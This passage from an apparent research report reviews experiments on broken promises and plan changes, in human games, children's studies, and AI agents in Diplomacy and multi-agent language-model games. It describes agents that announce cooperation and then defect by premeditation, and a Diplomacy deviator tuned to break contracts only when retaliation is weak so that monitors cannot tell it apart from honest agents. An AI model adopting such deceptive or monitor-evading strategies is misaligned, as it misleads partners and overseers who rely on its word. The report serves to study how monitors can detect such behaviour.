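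Rand and colleagues offer two explanations for why a player might punish an act she knows was accidental. She may dislike earning less than her partner, whatever the cause. Or she may expect him to defect because he fears her retaliation, so she defects first. In the second case, proving that the act was an accident isn't enough to save cooperation, because the partner must also believe that she will accept the proof.

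### Hearing what the partner claims

Arechar and colleagues replaced this proof with messages in which players were free to lie. With each move, a player had to send either "I chose A" or "I chose B", and the partner saw the message together with the final move. A player who had chosen to defect could therefore claim to have cooperated and blame the computer for the defection.

| | Benefit of 3, no messages | Benefit of 3, messages | Benefit of 4, no messages | Benefit of 4, messages |
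|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to cooperate, first round | 39% | 28% | 47% | 60% |
| Chose to cooperate, all rounds | 25% | 21% | 33% | 44% |
| False messages | – | 32% | – | 22% |
| False messages among chosen defections | – | 40% | – | 39% |

Messages clearly helped when the benefit was 4. The evidence that they did harm when the benefit was 3 is weaker, because the fall in first-round cooperation was only marginally significant (p = 0.063) and the fall over all rounds could well be chance (p = 0.313). Arechar and colleagues suggest that messages players had no reason to believe may have made them more suspicious.

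Most messages were honest in both versions, although more than 90% of participants lied at least once. Nearly all the lies were claims to have cooperated. Defectors were about equally likely to lie whatever the benefit (last row of the table). People told fewer lies with a benefit of 4 mainly because fewer of them defected.

People who had chosen to cooperate almost always said "I chose to cooperate", while people who had chosen to defect said it about 40% of the time. The claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 and cuts the odds that a defection was deliberate by more than half. Under Farrell and Rabin's test, the claim should carry no information because defectors also want their partners to believe it, but many defectors told the truth.

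After a visible defection, a claim to have cooperated was rarely credible. With a benefit of 3, about 96% of visible defections were deliberate, compared with 92% of those accompanied by such a claim. With a benefit of 4, the figures were about 90% and 76%. An admission of defection was much better evidence, because hardly anyone who chose to cooperate claimed to have defected.

Players gave more weight to a partner's claim if the partner's record supported it. With a benefit of 4, players forgave a partner who defected but claimed to have cooperated 52% of the time if the partner had visibly cooperated and said so in the round before. They forgave only 16% of the time if the partner had also defected and claimed to have cooperated in the round before. What the partner said also mattered, since players forgave an admitted defection after a cooperative round only 29% of the time.

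*Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, a 2016 draft of the study by Arechar and colleagues, reports how this trust affected earnings. The figures cover people who opened every game by cooperating and saying so, with a benefit of 4. When a partner opened with a defection but claimed to have cooperated, these people were more likely than others to cooperate in the next round (70% against 49%). They earned 0.30 points per round more than others if the claim was true and 0.18 less if it was false. At these rates, trust raises earnings only if fewer than about 62.5% of the claims are lies. In the 53 games of this kind, 33 claims (62%) were lies, so the trusting players roughly broke even.

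Liars scored higher than other participants when the benefit of cooperation was low. With a benefit of 3, the 20% of participants who usually opened by defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned an average of 0.43 points per round, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. With a benefit of 4, about half of the participants usually opened with honest cooperation, and they earned 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the rest.

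Two fixed messages allow only very limited communication. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) tested communication when players saw each other's actions exactly, when both saw the same noisy signal, and when each saw a private noisy signal. Communication helped in all three cases. People who can negotiate may agree in advance how to treat a bad signal, which a player who can only say "I chose A" can't do. But the experiments differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that richer communication made the difference.

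### What proof is worth compared with a claim

The versions with a benefit of 3 allow the closest comparison between proof and claims, because the payoffs and error rates were the same:

| | Intentions shown (Harvard) | Intentions claimed (Nottingham) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without the information | 32% | 25% |
| Cooperation with it | 60% | 21% |
| Change | +28 points | −4 points |
| Change in average earnings per round | +0.21 | −0.03 |
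| Followed the intention when it conflicted with the final move | 84% | 29% |

The earnings follow from the cooperation rates, because each cooperative move that goes through creates a net gain of 1 point for the pair. The computer makes 12.5% of moves cooperative even if nobody chooses to cooperate. Average earnings were therefore about 0.37 points per round with intentions hidden and 0.58 with them shown, so proof of the partner's intentions was worth about 0.21 points per round to each player. Claims without proof added nothing to earnings or slightly reduced them.

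Claims helped more when cooperation was already sustainable without them. Messages raised average earnings by about 0.17 points per round (22%) with a benefit of 4, and proof raised them by about 0.72 points (21%) with a benefit of 8. These similar percentages don't show that claims are as good as proof, because the benefits differ and nobody tested proof with a benefit of 4. The results suggest that a monitor should do most of its checking where honest agents have little to gain from cooperating, since claims are least reliable there.

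These estimates are rough because no study compared proof and claims in the same laboratory. The Nottingham participants might have cooperated less than the Harvard ones even if they had seen each other's intentions. The proof was also free and always correct, so an ordinary check that sometimes fails is probably worth less than 0.21 points to a monitor.

### Accidents without reasons

The errors in these experiments were unusually simple. Players knew how often errors happened, and both saw the same final moves, so neither had to consider that a move had been misread. They also sent their messages before they knew whether the computer would reverse their moves, so they were stating their intentions rather than making up excuses after a reversal.

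The errors also had an unusually clear cause, since the computer made them by changing players' choices. Rand and colleagues asked 96 people online to rate, from 1 to 7, how intentional a bad outcome was after a player had made the cooperative choice. The average rating was 2.27 among people who read that the computer might change the player's choice, and 3.33 among those who read that the player had chosen between two lotteries with the same odds. Many real failures are more like the lottery. A supplier who uses a cheap carrier chooses to risk losing a parcel without intending to lose it, and customers may forgive this less readily than the players forgave the computer's errors.

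Most importantly, the players never learned anything that gave them a good reason to change their plans. They could defect by accident, for gain or in retaliation, but not because a child was ill or the corn was too wet to cut. They therefore needed to know little more than what a partner intended. In Hume's example, the neighbour with a sick child and the neighbour who wants the day off both intend to stay at home, so a monitor that could see only their intentions would treat both as defectors.

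## Experiments on how people judge reasons for breaking a promise

When an agent deliberately deviates from a plan, a monitor has to judge whether its reason is good enough. Psychologists have mostly studied this judgement in young children, to find out when people begin to understand promises. In a typical experiment, a puppet agrees to do something with a child, then leaves early or comes back empty-handed, and sometimes gives a reason. Economists have mainly studied adults, asking why people keep promises they could profit from breaking.

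### Unwilling, ignorant or unable

Three-year-olds can distinguish some causes of a broken plan without hearing any explanation. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (*Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, 2017) had 72 pairs of children agree to play a game together. The children tried to win marbles to "feed" to an elephant (BOLD, *Even three-year-olds have a keen sense of fairness*). Halfway through, one child deliberately stopped playing properly (at the researchers' prompting), turned out not to know how to play, or could not continue because the apparatus broke.

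When the partner defected deliberately, the other child protested and later told on the partner. When the partner seemed not to know the game, the child taught the partner how to play, and when the apparatus broke, the child blamed the apparatus. But these children were in the same room as their partner and could see much of what had gone wrong. A monitor that sees only that the result is missing has to rely on what the agent tells it.

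### Asking, telling and walking out

Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), in *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, tested whether it matters how a partner leaves. A child and a puppet agreed, with an "okay" and a high five, to collect beads from a machine whose largest cylinders needed two players. In the middle of the game the puppet did one of three things:

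- It said that it had forgotten something and asked whether it could go, and the child agreed.
- It said that it had forgotten something and left.
- It left without a word.

Each version had 24 three-year-olds and 24 five-year-olds. Out of these 48 children:

| | Asked and got permission | Gave notice | Left without a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protested as the puppet left | 4 | 13 | 30 |
| Wanted the puppet scolded | 10 | 30 | 30 |
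| Thought it deserved a bracelet | 41 | 30 | 27 |

When the puppet gave notice that it was leaving, the children protested less than half as often as when it left in silence, but just as many wanted it scolded afterwards. In Singh's terms, the puppet cancelled its commitment by giving notice and obtained a release by asking, and only the release made much difference to whether children wanted it scolded.

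Releasing the puppet also helped the children plan. Those who had given it permission started collecting beads on their own sooner than the others, who waited longer for it to return. The puppet's explanation that it had forgotten something may have encouraged the waiting, since people who forget something often come back. An agent that abandons a plan should therefore make clear whether it means to resume.

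The low rate of protest after permission is partly a result of the design, because a child who has just said yes has little to protest about. Kachel and colleagues also excluded six children who refused permission. If all six had wanted the puppet scolded, the share of children who wanted this would rise from 21% to 30%, still less than half the share after notice alone.

Five-year-olds protested less than three-year-olds. Kachel and colleagues suggest that the older children had learned that people seldom leave without a good reason. This would be a sensible use of a base rate, but it fits poorly with the children's later answers. Of the 24 five-year-olds whose puppet left without saying anything, 18 wanted it scolded, compared with 12 of the three-year-olds.

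### Helpful reasons and selfish ones

Having forgotten something is a fairly neutral reason for breaking a promise. *Young children judge defection less negatively when there's a good justification* (Li, Tucker and Tomasello, 2022) compared good reasons with bad ones. In the study, 64 children, aged three and five, watched videos of puppets that promised to fetch a cool toy and came back without it. According to Duke Today's *Even Preschoolers Can Spot a Cop-Out* (2023), one puppet, for example, said he had to help a friend with his homework, another said he wanted to watch TV, and some gave no reason.

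The children generally thought it wrong to break the promise whatever the puppet said, but they judged it less harshly after a helpful reason. A selfish reason did not soften their judgment compared with no reason. By contrast, Kachel and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Banerjee, Bennett and Luke in which children aged four to nine thought a wrongdoer deserved less punishment after giving an excuse or an apology than after giving no account. The two results are compatible if an excuse has to be reasonably good before it helps.

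In *Should I stay or should I go?*, Bonalumi, Siposova and colleagues (2023) found no sign that a helpful motive made any difference. In their experiment, 60 three-year-olds each worked with a puppet partner to push tubes through a box and win stickers, which neither could do alone. As they began on the last tube, another puppet came to the door. It either tempted the partner to come and play with colourful balls or asked for help with an injured finger. The partner told the child why it might leave, asked what to do, and then asked directly whether to stay or go. Each child went through this twice, with the same motive both times.

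The children protested in 52% of these trials, let the partner go in 32%, and said nothing relevant in the rest. The partner's motive had no significant effect (p = 0.448). But with about 30 children for each motive, the experiment was likely to detect only a difference of roughly 30 percentage points or more.

Bonalumi and colleagues also tested how well the children could give reasons for their own choices. They expected the better reasoners to be more willing to release a partner who wanted to help, but these children released the partner less often (p = 0.006). The researchers speculate that children who argue well are used to getting their way.

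Kanngiesser, Mammen and Tomasello put children in other roles in two 2021 studies. In one, 80 children made a promise themselves, and both three- and five-year-olds at first kept it whether the reason to break it was helpful or selfish. In the other, 65 children chose an ending for a story about someone else's promise. Five-year-olds chose the broken promise more often if the character broke it to help someone, while three-year-olds did the reverse. Bonalumi and colleagues note that the children may have been choosing the ending they expected rather than the one they approved of.

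### Why the children's reactions differ

The results for three-year-olds are hard to reconcile at first sight:

| Study | Explicit promise | Child's role | Response | Effect of a helpful reason at age three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Victim | Judging the act | Milder judgement |
| Bonalumi and colleagues | No | Victim | Protesting or releasing | None detected |
| Kanngiesser, first study | Yes | Promiser | Keeping or breaking the promise | None detected at first |
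| Kanngiesser, second study | Yes | Bystander | Choosing an ending | Fewer choices of the broken promise |

The missing promise may explain the result with the stickers, because if the puppet owed the child nothing, it needed no excuse. But the children protested in about half of the trials, and some told the puppet that it "should" stay, so many of them apparently felt it owed them something.

The children's potential loss may matter more. Proft, Waddington and Koymen (2025) describe how young children first judge a harm by its severity and only later give more weight to the wrongdoer's intentions. A child who needs a partner to reach the last sticker loses it whether the partner leaves to play or to help, whereas the children who watched the videos lost only a look at a toy.

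Unlike a judgement, protest may also persuade the partner to stay, so a child who wants the sticker has a motive to protest however good the partner's reason is. A monitor should expect the same from anyone harmed by a deviation. It can learn from complaints who lost something, but they are poor evidence of whether the victim would accept the change on reflection.

The experiments also differed in how easily the children could compare reasons. In the study by Li and colleagues, each child encountered helpful reasons, selfish reasons and silence, while each child in the sticker box experiment encountered only one motive. Bonalumi and colleagues point out that wanting to watch TV does not prevent a puppet from showing a toy first. The children may have rejected this excuse because it was irrelevant rather than because it was selfish.

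Earlier experiments used written stories, and children seemed to understand commitment at a much later age than in recent experiments. Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment*, describe one in which Peter fails to meet Fiona at a swimming pool. Children aged five to ten rated how naughty he was. Only the oldest group, with an average age of nine and a half, thought him naughtier if he had agreed to come. Vasil, Provençal and Tomasello (2024), in *Effects of "We"-framing and partner number*, attribute the age difference to method, because recent experiments observe what children do when a partner leaves them. None of the studies in the table changed these factors one at a time, so they can't show which one explains the disagreement over motives.

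### Why adults keep promises at all

How much a broken promise reveals about an adult depends on why adults keep promises. If they kept them only for fear of being caught, a promise would be worthless whenever no one could observe whether it was kept. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied this with a game in which one player can end the game at once, leaving both with $5, or trust a partner. The partner can then take $14 and leave the first player nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which pays the first player $12 unless it comes up one. A first player who gets nothing therefore can't tell whether the partner took the $14 or rolled a one.

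Partners who can send a message beforehand often promise to roll, and these promises increase cooperation. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to *guilt aversion*, a dislike of letting others down. A promise leads the first player to expect more, so the partner would feel guiltier about taking the $14.

In *Why do people keep their promises?*, Vanberg (2008) objected that the same behaviour could come from a wish to keep one's word, whatever the other person expects. To separate the two explanations, he gave some players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. A player might then face someone who expected cooperation because of somebody else's promise. He found that expectations could not account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake.

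In a later experiment with a similar game, some messages were not delivered. When the message arrived, 59% of players who had promised to roll did so, compared with 45% of those who had not promised. When it did not arrive, the figures were 39% and 11%. Players who had promised were thus more likely to roll even when the first player never received the promise and so could not have relied on it. This fits Vanberg's explanation, but people who choose to promise may also be more cooperative to begin with.

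If promises bind people through expectations, an agent that wants to drop a plan should weaken its obligation by warning its partner early, because the partner then stops counting on the action. If people value keeping their word in itself, a warning is not enough, and the agent needs a release or a weightier reason. The children who wanted the puppet scolded even though it gave notice seem closer to the second view, but they were judging someone else's promise and had lost the beads that needed two players.

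The wording of a promise matters too. In Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), *Broken Promises*, letting players send only a ready-made promise or no promise worked much less well than letting them write freely. A monitor that knows how often people keep promises they wrote themselves should therefore expect them to keep ready-made ones less often. Being observed seems to matter less. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated that paper's experiment under double-blind conditions, so that players had no reason to worry about what an outsider would think, and got results statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

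### Backing down and giving an explanation

A leader who threatens to use force and then backs down may lose public support, even though there is often a respectable reason for backing down. The political scientists Levendusky and Horowitz tested this in 2012 with survey experiments in which Americans read about such a president. The president lost much less support if he said that new information had made backing down the right decision. The respondents could not check the information, so the experiments measured the effect of claiming a good reason, which a president who had simply lost his nerve could also have done.

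People also tend to accept inability as a reason. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt's 2003 meta-analysis combined 54 independent samples of people who had or had not received an explanation for a decision that affected them. It distinguished excuses, which deny responsibility ("we had no choice"), from justifications, which accept responsibility but appeal to a higher purpose. This sense of "justification" is narrower than the one used in this report. Explanations made decisions seem fairer and improved people's responses to them, and excuses worked better than appeals to a higher purpose.

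Agents therefore have some incentive to say that they could not keep a plan when they chose not to. A monitor can partly counter this by asking for evidence of the obstacle. It can often confirm obstacles such as a broken leg or a closed road, but an agent that says it broke the plan for a more important purpose is asking the monitor to agree with its priorities.

### Less blame or more trust

An explanation can lower blame for a past deviation, make people willing to rely on the agent again, or both. For example, a neighbour who misses the harvest because their child is ill is not to blame, but if the child is ill one week in four, a farmer who needs help on a particular day should still ask someone else.

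The evidence that explanations lower blame is fairly good. Children judged a broken promise less harshly after hearing a helpful reason, and Americans punished a president less for backing down if the reason was new information. The sticker experiment is an exception, but it measured protest and release rather than blame.

There is much less evidence that reasons restore trust. Li and colleagues found that the puppet's reason had no effect on whether children liked it or would invite it to play. Kachel and colleagues found that the way the puppet left the bead game did not affect whether children chose it as their next partner.

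Trust may never have fallen, so these results don't show that good reasons fail to repair it. Children were as willing to play with a puppet that had broken its promise in order to watch television as with one that had done so to help a friend. Li told Duke Today that children of this age don't yet conclude from a lame reason that someone is a bad friend. Every puppet in that experiment broke its promise, so there was no promise-keeping puppet for comparison.

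In Shaw, Wild and Colquitt's analysis, explanations did make adults more cooperative. The explanations may have restored trust, but they may also just have made people less angry. A partner's record seems to matter too, since players in the noisy games described earlier were much more willing to forgive a partner whose previous move had matched its words. A monitor can reasonably use an agent's reason to decide on a sanction, but should consider how likely the cause is to recur before relying on the agent again.

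### Reasons that may be false

These experiments mostly test how far a reason excuses a broken promise once the listener believes it. The child at the sticker box heard the injured puppet ask for help, so the partner's reason was plainly true. The puppets in the videos could have invented the friend and his homework, but the children had no reason to suspect this. Neither the studies with children nor the study of presidents required participants to tell true reasons from invented ones.

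This leaves out most of the monitor's problem, because a defector can choose the reason that works best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest agents who deviate give a helpful reason 60% of the time and otherwise admit to mistakes or bad planning, while defectors claim a helpful reason 90% of the time. Hearing a helpful reason multiplies the odds of defection by 1.5. In the report's opening example, this would raise the probability of defection after a deviation from 32% to 42%. The monitor would be wrong to become less suspicious after hearing a helpful reason it could not check.

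We can't tell from the noisy games how often defectors really do this, because players in those games did not have to invent a plausible story.

A better test would randomly give some promisers a real emergency and others only a tempting alternative, then let both groups explain themselves in their own words. Listeners would decide whether to punish each promiser and whether to trust that person again, and would earn more for each correct decision. Because the experimenters would know each promiser's true reason, they could count how many false reasons listeners accept and how many true ones listeners reject, then measure how much giving listeners a chance to check the reasons reduces each error.

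## AI agents that break announced moves in games

To run such a test, researchers need to know why each participant broke a promise. This is easier with AI agents because researchers can program their motives and ask to see their private plans. Many of these experiments use games, where the payoffs show who gains and loses from each deviation.

### Broken contracts in Diplomacy

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues built agents with known motives for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, each trying to capture a majority of the supply centres. They negotiate before each turn and then all move at once. Players need one another's help to make progress, but the rules don't oblige them to keep agreements.

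These agents are older than today's language-model agents and didn't negotiate in words. They were neural networks that had learned from records of human games and then improved by trial and error. They could only agree on contracts for the next turn. A contract restricts each player to a subset R of its legal moves, and a player violates it by making any move outside R. Kramár and colleagues tested two types:

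- Under a peace contract, neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help another unit to do so.
- Under a full contract, each player commits to exact orders for all its units.

When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won more often than agents that could not communicate. The advantage was up to 56% with peace contracts and up to 149% with full ones. Kramár and colleagues then made contracts non-binding and compared several kinds of agent:

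| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Baseline negotiator | Keeps every contract |
| Simple deviator | Plays as if it had agreed to nothing |
| Conditional deviator | Assumes that its partner will keep the contract and picks the most profitable move, whether or not the contract allows it |
| Binary negotiator | Keeps contracts, but makes no more of them with a partner that has broken one |
| Sanctioning agent | Keeps contracts, but tries to make a partner that has broken one lose |

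An agent i normally chooses the move that gives it the highest estimated probability of winning, Vᵢ. Once a partner j has broken a contract, a sanctioning agent instead maximizes

Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where α is the weight it puts on hurting the violator. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1, so a sanctioning agent gives up one percentage point of its own chance of winning if this costs the violator more than one point.

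Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as baseline negotiators. Their advantage over binary negotiators was much smaller. When sanctioning agents were in the majority, conditional deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents.

Kramár and colleagues then designed a deviator that keeps its contracts until breaking one would bring a large immediate gain and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds to give it the best results against six sanctioning agents. It kept 99.8% of its peace contracts, yet still won 1.7% more often than its opponents. If every game has one winner, it won about 14.5% of games and each opponent won about 14.3%. With full contracts, it kept 99.7% and won 1.0% more often.

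In games where this deviator broke a peace contract, it did so on turn 82 on average, and the games lasted 101 turns. It won 53% of these games. Human players sometimes use the same strategy. Until the break, the deviator's record looks the same as an honest agent's, so a monitor can't use it to tell them apart. But the monitor can estimate the same two quantities the deviator uses, and rely less on a contract when the other agent has a lot to gain and little to lose by breaking it.

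Sanctioning also disadvantages the agents that do it. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is not quite stable, because an agent can gain a little by occasionally breaking a contract or by no longer punishing others.

The sanctioning agents had a much easier job than most monitors because they saw every move and could check whether it was in R. Kramár and colleagues also counted no violation as justified or accidental, so false alarms were impossible, even though the simple deviator plays just like an honest agent that has forgotten what it agreed to. Ruling out false alarms makes permanent sanctions look safer than they are. If honest agents broke 1% of their contracts by accident, an agent that made 50 contracts would have about a 40% chance of breaking at least one and being sanctioned for the rest of the game.

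### Private plans, announcements and actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied language models, which can describe their plans in words. Groups of five agents played six different games for ten rounds each. Every round had four stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down the move it intends to make, what it will announce, and how it will react to the others.
2. The agents announce their moves in turn, and each sees the announcements made before its own.
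3. Each agent sees all the announcements and chooses its actual move.
4. The agents see everyone's moves and payoffs, then rate how much they trust one another. Each agent sees its own ratings when it plans the next round.

When an agent chooses its move, the prompt repeats its plan and its announcement, so it is unlikely to break the announcement because it forgot. Forgetting is a more plausible cause in the game with wood and stone that Yao and colleagues studied.

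The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. Newer models may behave differently. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups of five agents that all used the same model. The figures in brackets are the share of these breaks that Shi and colleagues classify as premeditated, meaning the announcement already differed from the private plan.

| Game | Rules | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
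|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Everyone orders a cheap or an expensive dish, and they split the bill equally | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol bar | Going to the bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the commons | Everyone catches up to 5 fish, but all get nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
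| Volunteer's dilemma | Someone has to give up 1 point, or everyone loses 5 | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | Everyone can pay tokens into a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | Everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest across the games. Llama followed through on 90% of its announcements in the fishing game but almost none in the bar game. A monitor therefore can't safely use an agent's record in one kind of task to predict whether it will follow through on its announcements in another.

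Across all these groups, agents broke 49% of their announcements, and about 79% of the breaks were premeditated. If an agent already intended to do something other than what it announced, it probably didn't change course because of something it learned afterwards, which is one innocent explanation for a break.

A monitor that could read the agents' private plans would also get some warning before an agent broke its announcement. Agents broke their announcements 90% of the time when the announcement differed from the plan, compared with 17% when the two matched. A mismatch was nearly ten times as common before a broken announcement as before a kept one.

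But the warning would have been misleading for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where agents broke only 7% of the announcements that differed from their plans, compared with 35% of those that matched. This is probably because agents heard some of the other announcements before making their own. An agent might plan to volunteer, hear that someone else will, change its mind, and truthfully announce that it won't.

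The measure has other weaknesses. In games where agents choose a number, an agent might plan to catch 3 fish, announce 2 and catch 5. Shi and colleagues say they don't count this as a premeditated break, but their formula would. Their prompts may also have encouraged deception, because they used them to tell agents to maximize their own outcome and to ask separately what the agents would do and what they would say. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect what drives a model's choice.

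*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also compared what agents do, think and say. It gave 11 language models and 50 people separate scores for their moves, reasoning and messages in 24 games. The best models got better results than people, but people's three scores were closer together. In a simple form of poker, for example, people scored 72 for their moves, 70 for reasoning and 68 for messages, while the model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 85, 94 and 50. These scores largely measure how well an agent does each thing, so similar scores don't prove that its actions matched its words.

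### A broken announcement that harmed nobody

Premeditation shows that an agent didn't mean what it announced, but not that the agent was trying to take advantage of anyone. The diner's dilemma illustrates the difference. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who orders it and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2. With five diners, the payoffs are:

| Orders | Each person who ordered cheap | Each person who ordered expensive |
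|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 3 | – |
| One expensive, four cheap | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Four expensive, one cheap | −1.8 | 3.2 |
| All expensive | – | 2 |

Ordering the expensive dish raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8, whatever the others do, but lowers each other diner's payoff by 1.2. This makes it equivalent to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke nearly all of their announcements in this game, but in opposite ways:

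| | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Usual announcement | Cheap | Expensive |
| Usual order | Expensive | Cheap |
| Announcements broken | 97% | 98% |
| Share of breaks premeditated | 100% | 100% |
| Average trust in one another (1 to 5) | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| Average payoff | 2.00 | 2.99 |

The GPT agents said they would cooperate and then defected, while the Llama agents announced the selfish order and then made the cooperative one. If a Llama agent had kept its word while the others ordered cheaply, it would have earned 6.8 points and the others 1.8 each. By breaking its word, it earned 3.8 points less and each of the others earned 1.2 more. Anyone who had relied on its announcement would have paid a smaller bill than they expected. This change of plan isn't defection, because the agent gained nothing at anyone's expense.

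A monitor that only counted broken announcements would treat the two groups alike. To tell them apart, it has to look at what the agents ordered and who was harmed as a result. Checking for premeditation wouldn't help, and neither would asking the agents how much they trusted one another. The lowest trust rating, "will definitely defect/lie", didn't distinguish between lying and defecting.

Llama's habit did more harm in the bar game. Judging by the payoffs, Llama agents stayed home in all but one of 1,000 decisions, although they nearly always announced that they would go. Two of them could have gone each time and earned 10 points apiece. Anyone who believed the announcements would have avoided an empty bar.

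Agents can also keep announcements that do nobody any good. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and only 5% in the last, and Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8%. Both groups became more honest, but only Claude became more cooperative. Judging by the payoffs, the Claude agents were contributing about two tokens each to the pool by the last round, while the GPT agents were contributing almost nothing, as they had announced.

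### When different models play together

Shi and colleagues also mixed models in the same group. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents shared a bill, they ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points each. About nine in ten announced the cheap dish in the first round, but by the fourth round they all announced their real orders. Trust between them rose from about 1.3 to 4, although their orders hadn't changed.

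Llama did badly in these groups. A Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while they earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while they earned 2.62 each. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in how the models interpret announcements. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk, which binds no one, and order the expensive dish anyway. If this is right, a monitor has to find out how each model interprets announcements before it can judge a broken one, because an agent that considers its announcement non-binding might not treat a change as a breach.

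But some of the study's figures don't fit this explanation. In the all-Llama groups, each agent heard the others announce expensive orders and still ordered the cheap dish. In the mixed groups, the GPT agents announced cheap orders about 79% of the time and the Claude agents only about 14%, so a lone Llama agent that followed announcements should have ordered cheap more often with GPT. The payoffs imply that it did so less often, about 31% of the time with GPT and 52% with Claude.

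Llama may be more inclined than the other models to order the cheap dish, whatever the others announce, which would explain why it loses when they order the expensive one. But this wouldn't explain why two Llama agents placed among three GPT agents earned 2.85 points more per round than the GPT agents did. Shi and colleagues advise developers who combine models from different companies to test how the models interact, and that advice holds under either explanation.

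One agent can earn more than others without exploiting them. A Claude agent that announced first among four Llama agents earned 7.40 per round at the bar, while the Llama agents earned close to zero. The Claude agent was probably just going to a bar that the others had decided to avoid, and they would have earned no more if it had stayed at home.

### Who gains from a deviation

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of single-round games, classified broken announcements by who gains from them. It used the same six games to test nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two versions of Qwen3. Newer models than these now exist. The prompt told each model what it and the others had announced, then asked for its move, so the models didn't choose their own announcements.

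The models broke 56.6% of these announcements. Shi and colleagues sorted the breaks into four types, assuming that everyone else kept their word:

| Type | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Does not lose | 73% |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | 38% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Gains | 28% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | Does not gain | 19% |

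The last column matters because the games offer different opportunities to deviate. In the public goods game, for instance, every profitable deviation harms the group, so a model can't make a win-win deviation.

In one example from the study, three players fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The agent has announced a catch of 2, and the other two have each announced 4. If all three keep their word, they catch ten fish, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. If the agent catches 1 instead, the lake survives, the agent gets 1 and the others get 4 each. Catching none also saves the lake, but the agent gets nothing. A monitor that punished every broken announcement would punish the agent for catching 1, even though keeping its word would have collapsed the lake.

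Catching 1 fish is a good example of a justified plan change. The agent has learned what the others intend to do, and they would surely agree to the change if it asked. But it can't ask, because in both studies by Shi and colleagues agents can't say anything after they hear all the announcements. Some of the breaks these studies count may therefore be changes that an honest agent would have announced if it could.

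Low rates of broken announcements can also be misleading. The smaller Qwen3 model, Qwen3-30B, had the lowest rate, at 29%. It never broke an announcement in the public goods game, where doing so for gain would have hurt the group. But in about 80% of the weakest-link cases, it stuck to an announced effort when a different one would have earned it more without hurting the others. It may have favored consistency with its announcement, or failed to find the better move.

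The results for Llama-3.3-70B may help explain why the newer Llama model lost to GPT and Claude. In the diner's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B ordered the cheap dish every time the prompt said it had announced the expensive one. Because the prompt supplied these announcements, the model could not have chosen them as a trick. This makes it more plausible that Llama models tend to order the cheap dish regardless, though the two models may behave alike for different reasons.

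The classification considers one deviation at a time, so it can miss harm that several agents cause together. Suppose everyone in the volunteer's dilemma announces that they will volunteer. An agent that backs out gains a point, and nobody else is worse off as long as another agent still volunteers, so the deviation counts as win-win. But if all the agents reason this way, nobody volunteers and everyone loses 5 points. This happened in the first round of the repeated games, when 98 of the 100 Llama agents announced that they would volunteer and none of them did.

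A monitor should therefore ask what would happen if every agent in the same position made the same change. In the fishing example, if all three agents caught one fish fewer than they had announced, they would catch seven in total and the lake would survive, so the change passes this test. Backing out in the volunteer's dilemma fails it unless the agents can agree on who backs out.

Shi and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the models' written reasoning showed awareness of breaking their word. In about half of 20,428 responses that broke an announcement, the reasoning didn't mention the announcement. The share was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for the larger Qwen3 model. Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the high rates of premeditation in the repeated games. Models in the repeated games had to write a plan and choose their own announcement,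 while these models received an announcement they had never made and had little reason to think of it as a promise.

### Plans revised in public

In the trading game studied by Yao and colleagues, agents could exchange up to five messages each before buying, so they had time to warn their partners about a change of plan. The rule for detecting agreement abandonment takes account of this. It counts a purchase as abandonment if:

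- the agent publicly stated a plan that was specific enough for its partner to rely on;
- its final purchase was materially different;
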